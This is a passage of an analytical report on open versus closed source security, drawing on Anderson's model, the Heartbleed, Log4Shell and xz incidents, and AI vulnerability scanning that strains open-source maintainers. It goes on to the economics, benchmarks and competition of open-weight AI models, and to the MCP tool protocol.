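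1. With open code, defenders test for 10,000 hours and fix everything they find. The remaining flaws show up about once in 10,000 hours, so an attacker who can also read the code needs about 10,000 hours to find one.
2. With closed code, suppose every flaw takes five times as long to find. The defenders' 10,000 hours now achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the code.
3. Someone who could read the code would therefore need only about 2,000 hours to find a remaining flaw.
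4. The attacker cannot read it and takes five times as long, which is 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 hours.

Secrecy slows both sides by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

Anderson argues that closed code gives a software company little advantage, even though its staff can read the code and attackers can't, because outside testers soon do far more testing than the staff. In an invented example, staff test for 50,000 hours with the code, outsiders test for 2 million hours without it, and testing without the code takes five times as long. The outsiders' work is then worth 400,000 hours with the code, which makes 450,000 in total. An attacker without the code needs five times that, or 2.25 million hours. If the code were open, the attacker would need 2.05 million. Secrecy therefore gives the company an advantage of only about 10 per cent, which it would lose if opening the code attracted 10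 per cent more outside testing.

The answer changes if few outsiders test the software. With 10,000 hours of outside work, an attacker would need 260,000 hours to find a flaw in the closed version but only 60,000 in the open one. Anderson was thinking of large commercial products with tens of thousands of outside testers. Judging by Hill's figures, most free software projects probably attracted far fewer.

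### Who looks, who patches and how fast

The result also assumes that a system has many independent bugs, which people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson explained in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that real systems break these assumptions in important ways. He wanted the theorem to draw attention to those differences.

The safety of open code depends partly on who examines it. Anderson pointed out that volunteers tend to fix the faults that irritate them, so a hostile government may study an obscure part of Linux more closely than they do. Closed systems can also escape scrutiny. Banks used specialised processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years with no published attacks, mostly because few outsiders had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology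 became largely ineffective.

Someone also has to write a patch, or fix. According to one study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a supplier nine months to fix a flaw before publishing details of it, and the supplier spent them arguing about which department was to blame. Open code lets anyone write a patch without waiting for the supplier, although no one is obliged to write one.

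Users then have to install the patch. In Anderson's time, most attacks on networks used published flaws that already had patches. Open projects have an extra difficulty because attackers can learn where a flaw is from a fix in the public repository before users receive the new version.

Rare bugs favour attackers whether the code is open or closed. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker who tests for that long can expect to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find around 1,000 of the bugs, and the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 0.1 per cent.

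### Comparing open and closed products

*Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) compared published vulnerabilities in 17 widely used packages, including browsers, web servers and operating systems. In half of the comparisons, open software had more frequent disclosures of flaws than closed software, and in the other half there was no difference. The severity of the flaws did not differ significantly.

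More frequent disclosures could mean that the open programs were worse, or that more people were examining them and publishing what they found. A company can fix a flaw its own staff find without disclosing it, so the flaw may never enter the statistics. A comparison of only 17 packages could also have missed a moderate difference in severity.

Schryen later found that 17.6 per cent of published flaws remained unpatched in the median open package, compared with 30.4 per cent in the median closed one. The gap between Microsoft's own products was much wider. The company had left 4 per cent unpatched in Office 2003 and about two-thirds in its browser and email program. Schryen concluded that the supplier's policy mattered more than whether the code was open.

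Sam Ransbotham of Boston College looked at attacks instead. *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* used two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems. Attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open software than in closed software, and LinuxInsider reported that these attacks also began sooner and reached more targets. This is evidence against Siegel's claim, but it covers only flaws discovered after release. Any flaws that readers of open code had removed earlier would not appear in the data.

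Openness won in adoption, since much of the world now runs on open code. The evidence on security is much more mixed, so it is too strong to say that openness won decisively.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

OpenSSL is an open source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 the public learned of a flaw in it called Heartbleed, which researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon had found separately within about two weeks of each other. OpenSSL let a computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and getting the same message back. But the software did not check the message's length. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive other data from the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

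The faulty code had been public for about two years, and a project member who reviewed it before release had missed the mistake. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies depended on it. Very few people were looking at the code, whereas Raymond had written that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. This was the cost-sharing problem Lerner and Tirole had described, and several large companies responded by setting up a fund for neglected projects through the Linux Foundation.

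Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, an open source library that Java programs use to record events. It showed how hard it can be to deliver a fix. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba privately warned the library's volunteer maintainers that certain text could make it fetch a program from another computer and run it. An attacker might take over a server by typing the right line into a chat window. The flaw became public on 9 December, and attackers were soon searching the internet for vulnerable machines.

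The volunteers released a fix within days, though they needed further releases to complete it. Getting the fix to everyone was much harder. Google's researchers counted more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on the flawed code, about 8 per cent of those in the main public collection. Most of these used Log4j only through another package, so many organisations did not know they had it. Closed commercial products contained Log4j too. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

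In the xz case, an attacker abused the trust that open projects rely on. xz is a set of file compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One overworked volunteer maintained it. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share the work. He made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door, which could have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers.

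Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on PostgreSQL, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and publicly reported the back door on 29 March, about five weeks after its release. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the main stable versions that most servers run.

Reading the code in the public repository would probably not have exposed the attack, because Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release. But Freund could inspect every layer of his system, from the login program down to the compression library, without asking a supplier for permission.

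Closed software has the same problem with trusted insiders and suppliers. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in updates to Orion, a closed network management product from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and about nine months passed before a security company that was itself a victim discovered the attack. Two cases are too few to compare detection times, and Freund noticed the small delay partly by luck. Still, access to the code let him diagnose the cause fairly quickly.

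### When everyone depends on one component

Heartbleed and Log4Shell each did so much damage because so many organisations used the same component. Relying on one component so widely is called a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

Suppose a city relies on five services, each of which is down 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are down at a given moment is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If instead they all depend on one component that fails 1 per cent of the time, and go down only when it does, all five are down together 1 per cent of the time, which is 100 million times as often.

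Each service is just as reliable as before, so its owner may see no reason to change anything. The extra risk falls on the city, which can no longer turn to one service when another fails. Even if the shared component failed only 0.01 per cent of the time, it would bring down all five services a million times as often as independent failures would.

Sharing a component also has advantages. Five companies that pool their money can review one library more carefully than each could review its own, and they need to fix each flaw only once. The shared library may therefore fail less often than any of the five it replaces, so sharing is usually a good choice for a single company. But a government worried about every hospital's system failing on the same day may prefer that hospitals use different software, even if each system is slightly worse.

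Open code encourages monoculture because anyone can adopt it for free, but closed products can become just as widespread. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Open code gives users more ways to recover from such failures, since they can repair their own copies or pay someone else to do it.

Those copies can be hard to update, however. curl is an open source program and library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes a call from a large American power company that had found an outdated copy of the library on its Windows computers and wanted him to update it. He had to refuse, because thousands of Windows applications bring their own copies of curl, and only whoever built a copy can replace it safely. A single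 flaw can therefore affect all these applications at once, and each one needs its own update.

### AI finds bugs faster than volunteers can fix them

Open source projects have always lacked reviewers, and AI can now supply them even to a project with one volunteer. The early results were poor. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Stenberg described a stream of worthless AI-written reports, but also AI tools that found flaws other tools had missed. His project, curl, used to pay people for finding vulnerabilities, but ended the scheme in February 2026 because the junk reports had become so bad.

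Within weeks the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that 15 to 16 per cent of them now described genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before AI, and that they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they were seeing the same thing.

Also in April, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic said that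 verifying, reporting and patching flaws now limited progress more than finding them did. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Anthropic publishes a running count, and Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the figures for May. Comparing them with Anthropic's dashboard for November 2026 shows how the backlog grew:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
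| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent. But over the same period reports rose by 3,491 and patches by only 532, or about one new patch for every six or seven new reports.

These totals need some care. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it removed many duplicates in November. It had also sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be wrong. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic sells the model, so it benefits if people believe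 the model is powerful, but it also has a good reason not to publish unfixed flaws.

Stenberg's experience suggests that at least some of the patches are missing for a more ordinary reason: many reported vulnerabilities are not serious, and maintainers need time to check them. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last report was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The reports were mostly accurate about the code but greatly exaggerated the danger. The maintainers still had to read all 45, and eleven of the bugs were unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

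An Anthropic researcher using the same AI service also found curl's first high-severity flaw in three years. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The project moved up its October release to fix this flaw and 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

The work became exhausting for the maintainers. By May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, and Stenberg had already been working 50-hour weeks before the increase. His wife became worried about his hours. Stenberg wrote that the team could not ignore reports from AI, because the flaws were real and users would be left exposed. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. The maintainers went back to improving the program and, Stenberg says, remembered why they enjoyed it. When reports resumed in August, he counted only seven in the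 first week and one confirmed flaw, so the backlog he had feared had not built up. But by October he described the key maintainers as overloaded again.

That month curl began handling minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, because it was short of labour and wanted more people to help assess and repair them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before a fix is out, and curl still keeps serious flaws private.

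Paid developers are coping better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, which is open source, while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open source projects usually depend on volunteers. The main difference seems to be whether anyone has time to make repairs. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and gave $4 million to open source organisations. Credits can help developers find flaws and write patches, but they don't pay maintainers' salaries.

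### What AI changes in Anderson's argument

Anderson assumed that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them, which is now far from true. When a privately reported flaw goes unfixed for months, an attacker can still find it during that time.

This danger grows if different AI tools tend to find the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they do. The Swedish magazine etn.se reports in *New problem* that maintainers sometimes receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. The security company VulnCheck found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In Anderson's example with a million rare bugs, a defender had almost no chance of finding the attacker's bug first. If both sides use similar tools, that chance is much higher. Each patch is then more useful because it probably removes a flaw that an attacker would have found, but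 any delay is also more dangerous.

AI also weakens Anderson's answer to the company that keeps its code secret. He thought outside testers would soon do far more work than the company's staff, but a company can now buy a huge amount of testing for itself. In the earlier example, suppose AI raises the staff's testing from 50,000 hours to the equivalent of 2 million, while outsiders still do 2 million. An attacker would then need 12 million hours to find a flaw in the closed version and 4 million in the open one. The closed code would be three times as hard to attack as the open code, compared with 10 per cent harder before.

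That advantage exists only if the company does the testing and fixes what it finds, which customers can't easily check. It also depends on flaws remaining five times as hard to find without the code. Attackers can examine the compiled version of many closed programs, and if AI makes this easier, the advantage will shrink. Someone who runs a program only on their own servers has more to gain from secrecy, because attackers never receive a copy.

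On 29 April 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told staff to make its open source repositories private by default by 11 May. The health service magazine HSJ understands that it did so after researchers warned that Mythos could find flaws in open source software used across the NHS. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the health service's digital unit, objected. His *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) quotes a leaked message suggesting that the code would stay private "until we're on top of that risk". Digital Health's *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that he also defended the public's right to see the code behind their healthcare, which is a principled reason for keeping it open.

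Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, one of the researchers who found the flaws, told HSJ that restricting access "will not improve security". If the flaws that prompted the decision were in common software published by others, he is probably right about them, because hiding the NHS's own code would not hide that software. Attackers may also have kept copies of code the NHS had already released. Secrecy could still protect new code that runs only on NHS servers, especially if few outsiders were reviewing it. But NHS England would have to look for and fix flaws in that code at least as thoroughly as attackers look for them, and it could have used the same AI tools to do so while the code was public.

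## Open model weights and shared protocols spread (2019 to 2026)

Several of the largest AI developers have changed their minds since 2019 about which models to publish. They usually cite safety or fair access, but commercial and national interests have often favoured the same decisions.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs, but held back the full version, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It published a small version first, then two larger ones, and watched for misuse. In August two graduate students released a copy they had trained themselves, which was about the same size as the full model. OpenAI published the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

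GPT-2 was not a product, so safety was probably the main reason for the delay. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge for its successor, GPT-3, because safety and revenue both favoured a closed model. In 2020 the company kept the weights private and sold access through an interface, saying this would pay for research and let it cut off abusers. By then it had set up a for-profit arm and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

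Meta's models became open partly through a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA for non-commercial use to researchers who applied, so that people without huge computing budgets could study such models. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, which let anyone copy them. In July Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that let most businesses use it, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

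In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models were good for developers and for the world, but he also gave reasons specific to Meta. The company did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. It also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as it already depended on Apple's phones. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that the Llama licence was revocable and that Meta could stop releasing models at any time.

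In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and its licence allowed almost any use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the reasons for sharing were more cultural than commercial, but also that sharing attracted engineers and that secrecy would not hold rivals back for long. Publishing the weights probably also helped DeepSeek reach more users. Chinese developers were short of advanced chips, and other companies could now run R1 on their own chips. Foreign customers who would not send data to China could run it in their own countries.

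Artzi calls it only "likely" that an industrial policy lies behind the rise of China's open-model laboratories, because outsiders can't tell how much of their money comes from the state. By 2026 the national interest in open source was explicit. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, reports in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) that President Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source and for an international AI ecosystem of particular relevance to the Global South. Baker adds that China launched an international AI organisation that month with 29 founding member states.

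Meta, by contrast, kept the weights of its next family of models, Muse Spark, closed. It partly reversed course in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. In an essay published with the model, Zuckerberg warned against a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He also asked for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

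In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) speaks of "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". Running this one at home takes two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Between 2024 and 2026 Meta's stated ideals changed much less than its policy, so the ideals cannot explain the policy changes. Its competitive position may explain more. Chan notes that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Lerner and Tirole had observed that companies are most tempted to open their code when they are behind.

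Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in July 2026 and came close to the best closed models on several tests. Moonshot's main business is AI models, unlike that of Meta, the large company that released Llama and had other income. It is therefore harder to explain why Moonshot would publish such a strong model as a way of selling something else.

### Who uses open models and who gets paid

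*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the downloads, and these are far smaller than the open models that compete with the best closed ones.

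The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. It warns that when developers withhold their data and code, their training choices become defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Two million published models therefore provide much less variety than one might expect, and a flaw in a popular one could spread widely, as flaws in OpenSSL and Log4j did.

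The best-known figures on open models' earnings give them 20 per cent of usage and 4 per cent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative takes these figures from Mozilla's 2026 report, and they match the results of Nagle and Yue (2025). *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, their paper, counted the tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) handled from May to September 2025 by OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. OpenRouter handled only about 1 per cent of the market.

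Price explains almost all of the difference between open models' share of usage and their share of revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much per token. If customers buy 20 tokens from open models at a price of 1 and 80 from closed models at a price of 6, open models earn 20 and closed models earn 480. Open models then have 20 per cent of the usage but only 4 per cent (20 ÷ 500) of the revenue. The lower revenue mostly reflects what users have saved, but it also leaves less money for training the next open model.

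Open models' share of usage has grown a lot since then. In July 2026 Mozilla put it at roughly a third, but still put their share of revenue at 4 per cent. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports an even faster rise at Vercel, whose gateway also connects customers to many models.

| Measure | Period | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 21% |
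| Revenue on OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 4% |
| Tokens through Vercel's gateway (Gillin) | December 2025 | 7% |
| Tokens through Vercel's gateway (Gillin) | August 2026 | 56% |

If open models had 56 per cent of tokens and still cost a sixth as much, they would earn about 17 per cent of the revenue. But people who choose a gateway, which makes switching easy, may be unusually willing to try open models. Large companies often buy directly from a developer. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together handled about 88 per cent of American businesses' use of models through paid interfaces. None of these figures includes companies that run open models on their own computers.

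### How far behind open models are

On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, and open models held the next four. Mozilla reports that the best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60 per cent as much. The gap widens whenever a closed developer releases a new model, as several have since September, and narrows as open developers catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that catching up takes about four months on average.

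Mozilla also estimated the delay from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them, and got 4.4 months. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If it doubled every three months, the same delay would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the delay stays constant.

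The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. Kimi K3, an open model, took first place in a contest where developers compare websites without knowing which model built them. It scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. But Anthropic's Fable 5 led it by 92 points on professional knowledge work. On the usual scale for such ratings, this means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, found 41 per cent of the facts hidden in a very long text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent.

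These tests may understate the gap between open and closed models. Interconnects says many of the most impressive advances in closed models seem not to show up on public benchmarks, and Artzi calls public benchmarks "a very poor measure of model capability". Both consider open models important, so neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

### Why buyers pay for closed models

In 2025 many customers paid more for models that scored lower on tests. In one example from Nagle and Yue, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost $2.00, yet customers used it far more.

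Open models are cheap largely because anyone can compete to run them. Sixteen companies on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests Anthropic set it.

Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and test scores and found that customers used the open ones 63 to 88 per cent less. They then estimated what customers would save by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored higher. Average prices would fall by about 70 per cent. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings came to $24.8 billion in 2025.

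The calculation assumes that customers should care only about price and test scores, but Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have good reasons to care about other things. The tests may miss reliability or safety. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model. Customers can also hold a large supplier responsible when things go wrong. Other reasons would be mistaken. Some managers told Nagle and Yue that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept requests to a Chinese model even if it ran on the company's own computers.

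Mozilla surveyed more than 950 developers and found that 79 per cent used open models, but only 51 per cent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. When asked about obstacles, 27 per cent named the cost of computing, 26 per cent security or legal compliance, and 24 per cent maintenance. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Mozilla concludes that open models lack tools more than ability. Another explanation is that running a model requires staff and servers, which the price of a closed model includes. In that case, some of the $24.8 billion would go on those expenses.

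Customers could also have saved much of the money without open models, because many closed models had cheaper closed alternatives. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models disappeared, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more. This estimate excludes any effect that competition from open models has in holding down the prices of closed ones.

### Open weights do not make models interchangeable

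Two open models may use different conversation formats, call outside tools in different ways and respond differently to the same instructions. The software that runs models also needs new code for each new design. An application built around one open model may therefore work badly with another. Closed models can be easier to swap if a service such as OpenRouter offers them through one interface. OpenRouter works like the converters in Farrell and Simcoe's list of ways to make systems compatible.

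Open weights do let users write a missing connection themselves and keep running an old version after its developer withdraws it, so they aren't forced to rebuild their applications.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise a different connection, the one between AI applications and outside tools. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to move a meeting. In the protocol's original design, the request goes through these steps:

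1. The assistant's application connects to an MCP server, a program that gives access to the person's calendar. They agree on which version and features of the protocol to use.
2. The application asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list, with a description of each tool and the information it needs.
3. The application passes the list to the model along with the person's request.
4. The model produces an instruction to use the tool for moving events, with the meeting and the new time.
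5. The application may ask the person to approve this, and then sends the instruction to the server in MCP's format.
6. The server changes the calendar and reports the result to the application, which gives it to the model so that it can write a reply.

MCP covers only the messages between the application and the server. The application translates for the model, which can be open or closed, so a company can replace the model without rewriting its connection to the calendar. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the new model will choose the right tool or that anyone will catch a bad request. Mozilla reports that users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93 per cent of the time.

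Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, which shows that a company can favour open interfaces without favouring open models. Open interfaces benefit Anthropic commercially because Claude is more useful to customers when it can reach their files and software, and Anthropic would rather have thousands of other companies write those connections. This fits Asay's view that companies share the layers they don't want to compete on. The protocol makes it easier for customers to leave Claude, but OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, so customers can switch to Claude just as easily.

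In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. O'Reilly calls this "at least a partial guarantee" of the protocol's independence. As with PyTorch, the code was already open, and the transfer changed who could decide its future.

### Are replaceable parts more important than licences?

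O'Reilly thinks the public debate about AI focuses far too much on weights and licences. In his view, a market stays open when people can easily replace one part with a better one. In the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft put as many features as they could into their web servers. Apache stayed a plain web server with a simple way to add extensions, and within a few years it was by far the most popular. O'Reilly thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are repeating Netscape and Microsoft's mistake by moving more of a product's behaviour into the weights.

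He expects most outside invention to happen in the software around the model, often called the harness, which controls what the model can see, remember and do. His colleague Addy Osmani told him that almost nobody Osmani works with changes weights, but that they rewrite their harnesses "pretty constantly". Mozilla likewise says that changing the harness can affect results more than changing the model.

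Apache had both a modular design and an open licence that let anyone copy it for free, so O'Reilly's example can't show how much each contributed to its success. Unix is better evidence for his argument because its licence was proprietary, although its many versions later became incompatible.

Modular systems are also of little use when no replacement part is available. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds, and Baker adds that it persuaded OpenAI to hold back its latest release. The restrictions lasted only weeks. A European company with a perfectly modular system could have switched to another American model, but the same government could have cut that one off too. Weights that the company had already downloaded would have kept working. Users who care about resilience therefore need both standard interfaces, which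 make switching easy, and open weights, which can ensure that they have a model to switch to.

### Where the comparison with Linux breaks down

Artzi points out that volunteers could contribute their time to Linux but cannot supply the hardware and electricity a leading AI model needs. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and Nagle and Yue put the cost at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

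Outsiders also contribute to open models differently than to open-source software. Linux's maintainers can combine corrections from 1,000 programmers in the next version, but when 1,000 people fine-tune the same model, the result is usually 1,000 separate models. Techniques for merging models exist, but according to Tan and colleagues, all the strongest open models in 2025 came from well-funded companies that trained them centrally. Many people do adapt open models, and Lambert and Brand found that 69 per cent of the new adaptations published in February 2026 started from Qwen, but Alibaba alone decides what goes into Qwen's next version.

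Baker notes that if an open model's owner abandons it, users keep the right to develop their own version but have little of the experience they would need, because they never took part in making it. She recommends that European governments have an exit plan for any open model developed without outside collaboration.

Linux also relied on companies such as IBM, but many of them worked on the same code, so if one left, the others could continue. Open models get their resilience from having several competing developers. Llama accounted for 37 per cent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and did not appear in Lambert and Brand's figures a year later. Its users had moved to other open models, mostly Chinese ones. They still depended on some developer continuing to release models, though not on Meta in particular.

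Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers who release their models must expect later returns. Some sell related products, as Hewlett-Packard did with Linux. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, bought Hugging Face in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Others may be attracting customers before raising prices. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6, the first such increase that Mozilla records for an open model. Other companies can run DeepSeek's published models for less, which limits what DeepSeek can charge and therefore what it can earn to fund its next model.

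Tan and colleagues propose that governments pay for training models, for computers to run them and for people to adapt and maintain them, because weights are "inert" without those computers and people. Switzerland has shown that a public consortium can train a fully open model, but public support has not yet produced wide use. In May 2025, one version of Llama had 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for a version of Ai2's Olmo. O'Reilly reports that Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and charities, has raised about $400 million of a planned $2.5 billion for a product built entirely from open parts. That is a large sum for public-interest software but may not pay for many generations of leading models. Baker, who ran Mozilla for more than 25 years, regards public-benefit funding for such models as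 an unsolved problem.

### Do open weights deter investment?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, objects that open weights deter investment because a company will not spend billions on a model if a competitor will soon give away one that is nearly as good.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, then earns $250 million a month after running costs until an open model catches up and those earnings stop. If catching up takes six months, the developer earns $1.5 billion, which leaves a profit of $500 million after training costs. If it takes four months, about the current average, the developer only breaks even. If it takes three months, the developer loses $250 million.

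In practice the profit does not disappear when an open model catches up. Nagle and Yue found that customers kept paying for closed models after open ones had beaten them on tests. This reluctance to switch looks wasteful, but it also protects the developer's investment. They also cite an estimate that companies would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which began with the release of R1. Nobody knows whether companies would have spent more without open competitors. If the rapid growth of open models in 2026 means customers are becoming less loyal, Ball's concern will matter more.

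The usual reply is that closed models have too little competition. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight developer Reflection and so has an interest in the answer, argues in a piece for the World Economic Forum that when three providers have 88 per cent of the business market, they can set prices and terms for everyone else, and that open models keep competition alive. Competition can also increase investment, because if a company stops improving, its customers can soon get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. Whether competition increases or reduces investment overall probably depends on how long a lead lasts. A developer with a few months' lead has a reason to keep investing, but it would have little reason to start if rivals could catch up within days.

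Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Artzi writes that if the accusations are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, lower spending on closed models would eventually slow open ones down too. Zuckerberg defends distillation on principle, and Chan quotes him as saying that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta was behind its competitors when he said this, so it stood to benefit from the principle.

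Distillation may be getting harder. Interconnects explains that the most valuable part of training an agent is now the set of practice environments in which it learns to complete long tasks, and a company can hide those more easily than its model's answers. If so, closed developers will be able to protect more of their investment without restrictions on open weights, and open developers will have to pay for more of their own research.

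## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers (2023 to 2026)

A model that can find software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Once a developer publishes the weights, both groups have the model and nobody can take it back. Anderson showed that openness in source code helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions, but there is no equivalent result for model weights. So people have to argue from evidence about particular threats, and for several years they disagreed about what that evidence should measure.

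### Measuring what a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that already posed by closed models, web searches and other existing tools. If an open model explains something about a virus that is already on Wikipedia, the explanation adds little risk, even if it looks alarming. They illustrated their six-step method with threats including automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other programs for flaws.

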